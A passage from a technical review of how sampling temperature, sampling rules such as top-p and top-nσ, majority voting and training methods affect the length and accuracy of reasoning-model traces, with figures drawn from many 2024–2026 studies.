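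The compressed Qwen3-32B looped in 28.8% of its traces at temperature zero and in 18.0% at 0.6. The share that hit the token limit fell from 26.2% to 13.2%, or about 65 fewer of the 500 questions. That drop is too large to be chance, and it accounts for the entire 29% fall in average length. If a trace that hits the limit counts as about 30,700 tokens, which fits the smaller model's figures, the traces that finished averaged roughly 3,000 tokens at temperature zero and 3,800 at 0.6. Some of that increase must come from hard questions that looped at temperature zero but reached an answer at 0.6.

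The compressed 8-billion-parameter model was too damaged for temperature to matter much. It looped in more than 90% of its traces at both settings.

Llama 3.1 8B's traces instead grew by 20%. It is a chat model without reasoning training, and the most likely explanation is that it rarely looped on these problems, so there were few very long traces for sampling to remove. Duan and colleagues found no loops in its answers to AIME 2025. The explanation remains uncertain because Pipis and colleagues saw it loop on AIME with greedy decoding, and Li and colleagues give no loop rates for their comparison. The 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, whose trace length changed by less than 3%, already answered 95% of ProsQA questions correctly, and easy questions cause fewer loops.

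These comparisons are all small. Li and colleagues tested each model on 60 questions and sampled three answers to each, so Llama's drop in accuracy amounts to four questions. The Qwen3 figures come from a single run, so the larger model's four-point gain in accuracy could be luck.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used easier material, 160 questions that ask which of two explanations better fits a short everyday story. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B produced extremely long traces more often with greedy decoding than with sampling, and some of these traces were loops. For gpt-oss-20b, the standard deviation of trace length across questions was 2,801 tokens with greedy decoding and 224 with sampling. The true difference is probably smaller, since the sampled figure appears to use each question's average over 25 runs,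 and averaging smooths out the occasional very long trace.

Above a temperature of 1, trace length can become erratic. Arthur also ran the three models at temperature 2 and measured how much the logarithm of trace length varied between runs on the same question. The typical spread for gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.42 at temperature 1 to 1.63 at temperature 2. For Qwen3-32B it rose from 0.28 at temperature 0.6 to 0.76 at temperature 2, and for DeepSeek-R1 it barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.22. The gpt-oss-20b runs used a top-p of 1, which keeps even very unlikely tokens available for sampling, and a high temperature makes those tokens much more likely.

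## Which temperature gives the most accurate answers, from one trace or from many?

With one trace per question, accuracy usually changes little between temperatures of about 0.6 and 1. Open reasoning models do worse at lower temperatures, mainly because they get stuck repeating themselves. Under the most common sampling settings, they also do worse at about 1.3 and above, because they sample very unlikely tokens. With many traces per question, some randomness is essential, and the best temperature depends on how many traces there are and how the final answer is chosen.

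### One trace

Two sweeps from 2026 found that temperature had almost no effect in the middle of the range. On three years of AIME and a 2025 Harvard–MIT competition, *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports average scores of 64.4%, 64.3%, 66.0% and 65.4% at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Average trace length stayed within 2%. The scores are consistent with 12 attempts at each of 120 problems. If so, the biggest gap is about 24 answers out of 1,440, which could be chance.

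Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems at four temperatures. Accuracy was 31.4% at temperature 0, 32.1% at 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1.0. They interpret this as a peak at moderate temperatures, but the best and worst scores differ by four correct answers, out of 156 per temperature.

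Those figures also mix runs with reasoning switched on and off:

| Temperature | Correct with reasoning (of 78) | Correct without reasoning (of 78) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 44 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 43 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 43 | 3 |

The drop at 1.0 comes entirely from the runs without reasoning. Salah and Muneer also report that reasoning multiplies accuracy by 6 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1. The 14.3 comes from 43 correct answers with reasoning and only 3 without, so two or three more lucky answers without reasoning would have roughly halved it.

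Low temperatures hurt models that loop more than models that don't. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Amplify Adjacent Token Differences*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on AIME 2024 at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. At low temperatures the model was less accurate and hit the token limit more often. It did best between 0.6 and 0.8 and got worse above that.

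This student loops often at any temperature. At 0.6, even with the token limit doubled, 23.5% to 42.5% of its AIME traces ran out of tokens, depending on the training method, and more than 80% of those repeated text word for word. Its best temperature range is therefore partly the one where it loops least without making too many other mistakes. A model that rarely loops may have a wider best range.

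### What happens above a temperature of 1

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested how temperature interacts with the rule that discards unlikely tokens. They ran six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on 123 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, with two attempts per problem and a limit of 32,000 tokens. These are four of the rules they compared:

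- Top-p, set here to 0.95, keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%.
- Min-p keeps every token at least 10% as likely as the likeliest one.
- P-less keeps every token whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws would pick the same token.
- Top-nσ keeps every token whose score is within n standard deviations of the highest score, with n set to 1.

| Rule | Accuracy at 0.6 (%) | Accuracy at 1.0 (%) | Accuracy at 1.3 (%) |
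|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 42.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 |
| Min-p | 41.7 | 41.8 | 36.0 |
| P-less | 31.2 | 33.1 | 37.5 |
| Top-nσ | 41.2 | 39.6 | 40.2 |

Greedy decoding scored 30.6%, lower than all of these sampling rules except top-p at temperature 1.3. In this test and a second one, 50% to 61% of greedy traces ended in a loop, compared with 3% to 21% under top-nσ.

The best temperature therefore depends on the sampling rule. It was 0.6 for top-p and 1.3 for P-less. At low temperatures, P-less keeps so few tokens that it behaves almost like greedy decoding, and its score at 0.6 is within a point of the greedy score. Raising the temperature makes P-less keep more tokens, which breaks up the repetitive loops, but it makes top-p keep too many.

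The second test ran four models on 194 problems from AIME and the hardest level of MATH-500. Top-p scored 57.2% at temperature 0.6, 57.1% at 1.0 and 39.2% at 1.3, while top-nσ stayed between 57.4% and 58.2%. Top-p had a large loss of accuracy at 1.3 in both tests, but a noticeable loss between 0.6 and 1.0 only in the first.

The earlier three-token example shows why top-p and top-nσ react so differently to temperature. The scores were 2, 1 and 0, and top-p with a threshold of 0.9 dropped the third token at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the top two tokens have only 81% of the probability, so top-p keeps all three. The effect is far larger with a real vocabulary. In tests of ten models writing long texts, the median number of tokens top-p kept rose from 2 at temperature 1 to about 90,000 at temperature 2.

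Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature. It keeps token i if

z_i ≥ z_max − n × σ

where z_i is the token's score, z_max is the highest score and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Temperature divides every score by T, which divides z_max and σ by T too, so T cancels. In the example σ is about 0.82, and the cut-off is 2 − 0.82 = 1.18, so only the first token survives. At temperature 2, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, the cut-off is 0.59, and again only the first token survives. A higher temperature still changes how often each surviving token gets picked when there is more than one.

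Another way to keep unlikely tokens out is to discard them before applying the temperature. Three common programs for running open models (Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang) apply the temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies it last. On LongProc, a test of long structured output, top-p at temperature 1.5 scored 1% with the temperature applied first and 25% with it applied last.

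Temperature barely affects some models. Coding agents built on Google's Gemma-4-31B solved 49% to 55% of their tasks at temperature 1.5 under every rule. Roush and colleagues suspect that this model's design caps the scores it gives tokens, which keeps its probabilities concentrated on a few of them, but they didn't test this. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had almost no effect on two Gemma 4 models solving mechanical engineering problems.

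### Why length matters

An older finding seems to contradict this. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 multiple-choice questions at temperatures from 0 to 1. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. In a larger test of GPT-3.5 with 1,000 questions, the differences were also well within what chance would produce. Above a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, where its text became incoherent.

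They recommended temperature 0 for problem solving because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy. That was reasonable advice for the 2024 models, whose short answers left little room for loops, but it is bad advice for a reasoning model that loops.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* compares models with and without reasoning on the same questions. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the models without reasoning became less accurate, except for the Gemma models, while gpt-oss-20b with medium reasoning effort became more accurate.

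At high temperatures, length works against reasoning models, because every token is another chance of a bad draw. Suppose each token has a small, fixed chance of being one that ruins the answer:

| Chance per token | Answer survives 500 tokens (%) | Answer survives 20,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 | 82 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 14 |

A tenfold rise in the risk of a bad draw at each token lowers accuracy by about 4 points for a 500-token answer and 68 points for a 20,000-token trace. The true loss is smaller because real reasoning models recover from many bad draws, but a temperature that is harmless for the short answer can still be too high for the long trace.

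Sampling errors do even more harm in coding agents, since one stray character can make a command unreadable. At temperature 2, agents built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model fixed none of 100 software issues with top-p sampling and 51 with top-nσ sampling.

### What the makers recommend or fix

Makers of open reasoning models mostly recommend temperatures between 0.5 and 1. According to Salah and Muneer, DeepSeek's documentation for R1 suggests 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. Alibaba's Qwen3 models usually default to 0.6. The recommended temperature can be higher for models trained differently. It is 1.4 for Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning.

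Users of closed models often cannot choose the temperature. When OpenAI first offered o1 to developers in 2024, it fixed the temperature at 1. Anthropic's 2025 models did not accept a changed temperature while extended thinking was on. Google let developers change the temperature on Gemini 3 in 2025 but advised them to leave it at 1, warning that lower values could cause loops.

Renze and Guven note that OpenAI raised its default temperature from 0.7 for GPT-3.5 to 1.0 for GPT-4 without giving a reason. A default of 1 makes some sense for a reasoning model, because it leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged.

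Outside researchers can't compare temperatures on models that fix the setting at 1, so nearly all the evidence here comes from open models. They can still sample several traces from a fixed-temperature model and combine the answers, because a temperature of 1 provides plenty of randomness.

### Why many traces need randomness

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a question on one attempt. If it makes K independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

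1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a probability p = 5% of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer is 64% with 20 attempts and 99.4% with 100. At temperature zero, repeated traces are nearly identical, so p is close to 0 or 1 for each question and further attempts add almost nothing.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how p changes with temperature for individual questions. They ran four open models, including gpt-oss-20b, on mathematics, coding and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically took 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

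Almost every question followed one of two patterns. If the model solved it at temperature zero, its chance of success started at 100% and fell steadily as the temperature rose. Otherwise, the chance started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell. For many easy questions in the second group, the peak came at a temperature just above zero, so the model needed only a little randomness to avoid one wrong path.

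### Voting

Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to pick the right one. When a program can check the answer, as with software tests, a single correct trace is enough. Otherwise, the simplest method is a majority vote.

Ghosal and colleagues compared a vote with one long trace at the same total cost of 16,000 tokens. The vote scored about 22 points higher than a trace extended with "Wait", and about 47 points higher than one forced to an exact length. The 22-point gap matches the results for their smallest model on GSM8K:

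| Method | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One trace, stopping by itself | 385 | 82.2 |
| One trace, forced to continue with "Wait" | about 16,000 | 70.3 |
| Majority vote among several traces | 16,000 | about 92.3 |

Voting scored 22 points higher than the single forced trace, but more than half of that gap exists because forcing lowered the single trace's accuracy. Compared with letting the model stop by itself, voting gained 10 points and used about 42 times as many tokens. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

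Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison on AIME with QwQ, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and LIMO. Parallel traces found the right answer more often than repeated revision of one trace. They also proposed Shortest Majority Vote, which groups the traces by final answer and favours groups with more traces and shorter ones. They report that it clearly beat an ordinary majority vote.

Correct traces are usually shorter than incorrect ones on the same question, so length can help select an answer even if longer thinking does not cause the errors. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested the simplest such rule, which is to sample several traces and keep the shortest. On mathematics, this was 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate on average than picking a trace at random. Keeping the longest trace lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points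 across all the benchmarks.

Picking the shortest trace can also save tokens. If all the traces start together, the software can stop the rest as soon as one finishes, whereas voting requires most of them to finish.

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared majority voting on MATH, AIME and GPQA with more elaborate methods, including repeated revision and best-of-N, in which a second model scores the answers and picks one. Voting did better for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The study ran the methods that use the most compute, such as repeated revision, only once, so those results are noisy.

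Adding traces makes a vote worse when one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this with the law of large numbers. As the number of traces grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the likeliest answer wins in the end. Suppose a question has only two answers that the model ever gives:

| Traces in the vote | Vote is right if each trace is right 60% of the time (%) | Vote is right if each trace is right 40% of the time (%) |
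|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 68 | 32 |
| 25 | 85 | 15 |
| 101 | 98 | 2 |

When the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and never gives any particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will win a large enough vote. Voting suits AIME because there are 1,000 possible answers and careless mistakes tend to lead to different ones. A misreading that always produces the same wrong answer is harder to outvote.

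This suggests a reason to sample at a fairly high temperature when voting, since more randomness could make the wrong answers agree less often, but it could also lower the share of right ones. Zeng and colleagues sampled everything at 0.7, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

### Sampling at several temperatures

In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested whether spreading traces over a range of temperatures helps, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,024 traces at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy trace. They counted a question as solved if any trace reached the correct answer.

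Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, as in the single-trace sweeps. The number of questions solved at least once was higher with all the temperatures than with 0.6 alone, by 7.3 points on average across the four models and five benchmarks. These are the results for two of the benchmarks:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | AIME 2025, one temperature (%) | AIME 2025, all temperatures (%) | MATH-500, one temperature (%) | MATH-500, all temperatures (%) |
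|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 95.5 | 98.5 |
| 1.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 92.5 | 95.5 |
| 0.6 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 88.1 | 94.0 |

Using all the temperatures also meant 12 times as many traces, which could explain the gain by itself. To check this, Wu and colleagues took 13,312 samples from the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 at a single temperature of 0.7. The model solved no more problems than with 1,024 samples. With the samples spread over several temperatures, it solved two more of the 30 problems.

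Lucky guesses are a serious problem with this measure, because 1,024 random guesses on an AIME problem would include the right answer 64% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with human solutions on any problem where fewer than 3% of the traces were right. With 13,312 samples, the tested model reached some new correct answers, but GPT-5 found that these were guesses.

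They conclude that some hard questions can be solved at one temperature and not at another. Their main example is an AIME problem about counting the zeros of a function, which the model solved in 2 of 1,024 traces at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. That difference is too small to show much. If the true rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 traces would still contain no correct answer 13.5% of the time. With dozens of questions and 12 temperatures, there are many chances to see such a gap.

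Orly and colleagues replied to this work using much finer measurements. They agree that questions differ in their best temperature and that hard questions share fewer good temperatures than easy ones, but they found that this overlap shrinks only slowly as questions get harder. The best possible mix of temperatures beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of traces. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit the number of traces.

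An invented example shows why the number matters. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the hard ones need more randomness. At a low temperature, the model solves an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 0.5% of the time. At a high temperature, it solves them 70% and 5% of the time. A perfect checker picks out any correct answer:

| Traces per question | Solved at the low temperature (%) | Solved at the high temperature (%) |
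|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 38 |
| 5 | 51 | 61 |
| 50 | 61 | 96 |

With one trace, accuracy depends mostly on solving the easy questions reliably. After a few traces, the easy questions are nearly all solved at either temperature, so only the hard ones still affect the comparison. The best temperature for one trace is therefore a poor choice for 50 in this case.

Orly and colleagues also explain when two temperatures are better than one. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, and the model solves each question 4% of the time at that question's best temperature. If 100 traces are split evenly between the two temperatures, each question has an 87.0% chance of being solved at least once in the 50 traces at its best temperature, ignoring any successes at the other. If the model solves each question 2% of the time at a temperature in between, using that temperature for all 100 traces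 gives each an 86.7% chance, which is practically the same. If it solves each 3% of the time there, the chance is 95.2%.

One shared temperature is therefore at least as good whenever it keeps about half of each question's best success rate. It often does, because the chance of success rises smoothly to a single peak and then falls smoothly as temperature increases.

Splitting the traces evenly over many temperatures, as Wu and colleagues did, scored slightly lower than using one well-chosen temperature. But it needs no tuning, because some of the traces always fall in a good range.

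Both studies count a question as solved if any trace is right, so their gains depend on a reliable checker. Software tests and formal proof checkers come close to being one. A majority vote would discard an answer that only 2 of 1,024 traces reached. Wu and colleagues use voting, but to decide when to stop sampling. If at least 80% of the traces at each temperature agree, and all the temperatures agree with one another, their method treats the question as easy and stops sampling. This cut computation by 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model.

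### When one long trace is better

The case for many traces has an important exception. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), one long trace can be worth exponentially many short ones when a problem needs many steps in order and a short trace has to stop before the end.

Suppose a question has 20 steps, each with two possible results, and each step depends on the one before. A long trace works through all 20. A trace a quarter as long gets through five and has to guess the other 15, so it is right on average once in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 attempts. Those attempts use as many tokens as 8,192 long traces. Adding one step to the question doubles the number of short traces needed but lengthens the long trace by only one step.

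Voting wouldn't make the short traces accurate, because the right answer would be no more common than thousands of wrong ones. Changing the temperature wouldn't help either, since randomness can't replace the missing steps. This is consistent with the proofs that parity and similar tasks need traces about as long as the input.

DeepSeek's AIME results are a rough real-world parallel. A single trace from DeepSeek-R1 far outscored a vote among 64 short answers from GPT-4o. The two models also differ in training, so length explains only part of the gap.

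These results don't contradict those of Ghosal, Zeng and their colleagues, who compared parallel traces with a single trace forced to continue past its natural end. By then the model had usually done the necessary steps, and further text mostly went over them again. A model needs a longer trace when it stops or hits its token limit before finishing those steps. If it regularly finishes but makes different mistakes each time, extra traces are a better use of the same tokens.

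## Why do some models write longer traces than others?

Small models and distilled students usually write longer traces than large models and teachers, partly because they get stuck or make mistakes more often. Reinforcement learning can lengthen or shorten traces, depending on the problems and on how length affects the reward. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, often writes shorter traces than its predecessor because it does more of its reasoning within each token.

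### Smaller models write more

The looping study by Pipis and colleagues includes three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. With greedy decoding, they looped in 76%, 49% and 37% of responses to AIME problems. The smaller models still looped more often when a string had to repeat 60 times instead of 20 to count as a loop, and the rates were then 72%, 41% and 22%.

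Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the larger models in a family still wrote shorter responses than the smaller ones. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the hard steps that make progress are even harder for small models to learn, and they reproduced this on their graph task by limiting the model's capacity.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, counted the tokens in right and wrong answers from the two smaller DeepSeek students. The accuracies and overall averages below follow from their counts:

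| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Tokens when right | Tokens when wrong | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 83 | 3,518 | 11,519 | 4,890 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 93 | 3,204 | 10,436 | 3,717 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30 | 7,462 | 14,269 | 12,227 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53 | 6,953 | 14,576 | 10,510 |

On AIME, the two models' correct answers were about the same length, and so were their wrong answers. The larger model's average was still 14% lower because it was right more often, and correct answers were about half as long as wrong ones. If the smaller model had matched the larger one's accuracy while keeping its own average lengths for correct and wrong answers, its overall average would have been about 10,640 tokens, closing more than 90% of the gap. On MATH-500, matching accuracy in the same way would close about two-thirds of the gap.

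So the small model doesn't write much more on a problem that it solves. It fails more often, and failed attempts are long.

### The best length also falls with capability

A more capable model may also need fewer steps to reach its best accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 chat models on the hardest level of MATH. The best number of steps fell from 14 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

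Under their formula, the best number of steps is inversely proportional to how much the model can do in one step, so a fall from 14 to 4 would mean the largest model does about 3.5 times as much per step. Among the small GPT-2 models they trained on addition, deeper models also peaked at fewer steps.

Nadgir and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theory of reasoning as a series of choices. If a question has m possible answers, the best number of steps is

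steps = (2 / d′) × ln m

where d′ is how much of the task's variety the model's internal states capture. Bigger models capture more. With a million possible answers, raising d′ from 3 to 5 cuts the best number from about nine steps to between five and six.

The evidence from real models is thin, since Wu and colleagues used only 30 questions per model and counted steps instead of tokens. For their smallest model, the best length rose with the difficulty of the question (a correlation of 0.57), so a strong model working on hard problems can still need a very long trace.

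### Students and teachers

The two OpenThinker3 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, were trained on traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the 1.5B model looped in 30% of its AIME responses, the 7B model in 10%, and QwQ-32B in 4%. At high temperatures, when loops had largely disappeared, the OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B.

Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in learning. One of their main reasons is that a student model that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop exactly as often as the teacher.

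These students are also much smaller than their teacher, so the comparison mixes the effects of distillation and size. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student helps separate the two effects because it is the same size as QwQ-32B but looped about nine times as often, in 37% of its responses. Size can't explain that difference, though the models' different training data might.

The text already in the trace also matters. On the AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22, Pipis and colleagues cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's trace at its final loop, after the model had repeated the same mistake several times. When QwQ-32B continued from that point with greedy decoding, it got stuck in the same loop all five times. When it continued from an earlier point, it found the mistake and solved the problem.

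Reasoning models also loop more than related chat models. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model barely looped, but the reasoning models related to them looped heavily. The chat model Llama 3.1 8B did loop, but DeepSeek's distilled model built on Llama looped more. The threshold for looping was lower for the chat models, at only 10 repeats of a string, which should have raised their measured rates. But some of them had much lower token limits, which left less room for a loop to develop.

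Trace lengths differ greatly even without loops. Fatemi and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 mathematics chat model averaged about 560 tokens per response on MATH-500 and got 74% right. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size used nearly nine times as many tokens and got 83% right.

### Does reinforcement learning make traces longer?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without example traces. During training, its responses grew longer and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Many people took this as evidence that the model got better because it had learned to think longer.

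Fatemi and colleagues argue that the growth was mostly a by-product of the training method. They analysed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward R at the end of its response. R is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. When the setting λ is below 1, the average loss over a response of T tokens is roughly

loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

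and training tries to make the loss as low as possible. With the usual λ of 0.95, most of the credit or blame falls on about the last 20 tokens, and the method then averages it over the whole response:

| Answer | Loss at 1,000 tokens | Loss at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (R = −0.5) | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Right (R = 1) | −0.020 | −0.002 |

Training therefore penalizes wrong answers less when they are long and rewards correct answers more when they are short. A model that gets most answers wrong will drift towards longer responses, even if the extra text doesn't help.

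To test this, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its reward was always −0.5, so it had no successes to learn from, but its responses grew longer as the loss fell. This shows that length can grow without any gain in accuracy, but not that this happened in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was solving more and more problems.

DeepSeek also used a different method, GRPO, which scores each attempt against the average of its group. Fatemi and colleagues show that GRPO makes the model less likely to stop where a wrong attempt stopped and more likely to stop where a right one did. But the scores in a group always add up to zero. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, for example, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Steady growth in trace length under GRPO therefore probably needs another cause, such as longer attempts succeeding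 more often on hard problems.

Other evidence shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen traces:

- Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on programming problems, and its responses got shorter as its accuracy rose. Their GPT-2 model, which had learned solutions of several lengths, moved to the five-step solutions that were the most accurate.
- *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which reinforcement learning did not reliably make reasoning longer or more complex.
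- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, looked at small copies of the R1-Zero experiment. Several teams had seen self-correction emerge along with longer responses, but Liu and colleagues found it in the models before the training had begun.

How much a model writes to begin with seems to explain much of the disagreement. A model that starts with short answers to hard problems can gain from writing more, while one that already writes more than it needs can gain from writing less.

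Some of the extra length is useful, though. *Critical Thinking* (2025) compared models on ten reasoning tasks and found that those trained by reinforcement learning wrote more than chat models and also reached their best accuracy at greater lengths.

A short round of reinforcement learning made little difference to looping. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning by distillation, then added the reinforcement learning to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus. With greedy decoding, Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its responses and Phi-4-reasoning-plus in 45%, a difference small enough to be chance. Pipis and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning resembles distillation from a better version of the same model, one that keeps only its successful attempts, so it can lead to the same kinds of learning errors. QwQ-32B had much more reinforcement learning and looped least of all, but one model isn't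 enough evidence that the training was the reason.

### Length penalties

Developers can shorten traces by including length in the reward. Fatemi and colleagues shortened them without an explicit length penalty, by adding a second phase of training on problems that the model solves at least some of the time. On these problems, rewarding correct answers also makes responses shorter. Length fell by 40% to 54% with little or no loss of accuracy.

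Explicit penalties differ mainly in which responses they apply to:

- ALP subtracts an amount for every token and multiplies it by the share of attempts that solved the problem. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, each token costs 15 times as much as on a problem that only one attempt solved.
- RLOO-LP reduces the reward only for right answers, and by more if the answer is long compared with other right answers to the same question.
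- ConciseR, from *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards shortness only when every attempt at a problem is right.

All three are meant to prevent a model from learning to give up quickly on hard problems to save tokens.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested whether length helps by training copies of the same model in the same way but with penalties of different strengths. The resulting models differed mainly in how much they wrote. Accuracy usually rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

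That gap probably overstates the benefit, because 24.7% is the best result from several penalty settings and 19.5% is a single result. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the unpenalised version performed as well as or slightly better than the best penalised one.

Nohara and colleagues also checked whether the model's most common answer to each question was right. The share of questions where it was right kept rising with trace length, even where the average accuracy of single responses fell. As training lengthened the traces, the model's typical answer therefore moved towards the right one, but individual responses strayed from it more often. Ghosal and colleagues' bell-curve account assumes that the typical answer stays fixed, which was not the case in these results.

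The versions that write longer traces therefore lose less, or do better, when a majority vote picks the answer. Some of the straying may also come from responses that ran out of tokens, since the unpenalised Qwen3 model averaged 12,000 tokens and the limit during training was 16,000.

### Training a model to hit a target length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to write as much as the user asks for. They added "Think for n tokens" to each training question, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

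reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − length|

| Answer | Tokens away from the target | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 1.0 |
| Right | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.3 |

A correct answer that misses the target length by 1,000 tokens still gets a much higher reward than a wrong answer that hits it. The wrong answer gets the higher reward only when the correct one misses by more than about 3,300 tokens.

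After 700 further training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had an average trace length about 3% off the target on mathematics problems and 20% to 40% off on other kinds of question. By contrast, s1 did not keep to the limits in its prompts, perhaps because its training never penalised it for missing one.

Aggarwal and Welleck also applied s1's budget forcing to the same starting model. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher, because it had learned to finish within the budget, while budget forcing often cut the reasoning off halfway. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of length for both methods, with a slope of 0.24 for L1 and 0.37 for budget forcing. Budget forcing had the steeper slope because it did so badly at short lengths.

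A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as an upper limit. A wrong answer earns nothing, while a right answer earns 0.5 if it uses the full limit and more if it uses fewer tokens. This lets the model write less on easy problems. L1-Max often did better than the exact version with up to half as many tokens, and it matched a model with the same 4,000-token training limit but no length control.

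L1's targets stop at 4,000 tokens, so they cover only a small part of the range that reasoning models use. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model that the South Korean company Naver trained with the same two rewards but with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Learning from traces of several lengths

The choice of traces used for distillation can also control how long a model's own traces are. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model, solve the same problems three times, with instructions to think a little, a moderate amount or a lot. QwQ often didn't follow the instructions, so they sorted the three answers to each problem by actual length. They kept about 1,300 problems that QwQ had solved all three times, with answers that differed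 in length by at least 300 tokens.

Yang and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on three sets of reasoning traces, which averaged 1,588, 2,536 and 3,768 tokens. They paired each set with its own instruction, which worked as an effort setting after training. Low effort was best on GSM8K, and medium and high effort did better on harder problems. In a GPT-4o check of 100 training problems, the longer traces contained more rounds of reasoning with mistakes, which may be why training on them hurt the model on easy questions.

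They then had this model solve 50,000 more problems at each effort level and kept the shortest right answer to each. The table below shows the results of training the original chat model on these answers, averaged over five runs. The second row uses a randomly chosen right answer instead of the shortest, and the last row adds further training that favored short right answers over long wrong ones.

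| Training data | GSM8K (%) | Tokens | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens | AIME 2024 (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat model) | 95.3 | 297 | 82.8 | 556 | 14.7 | 856 |
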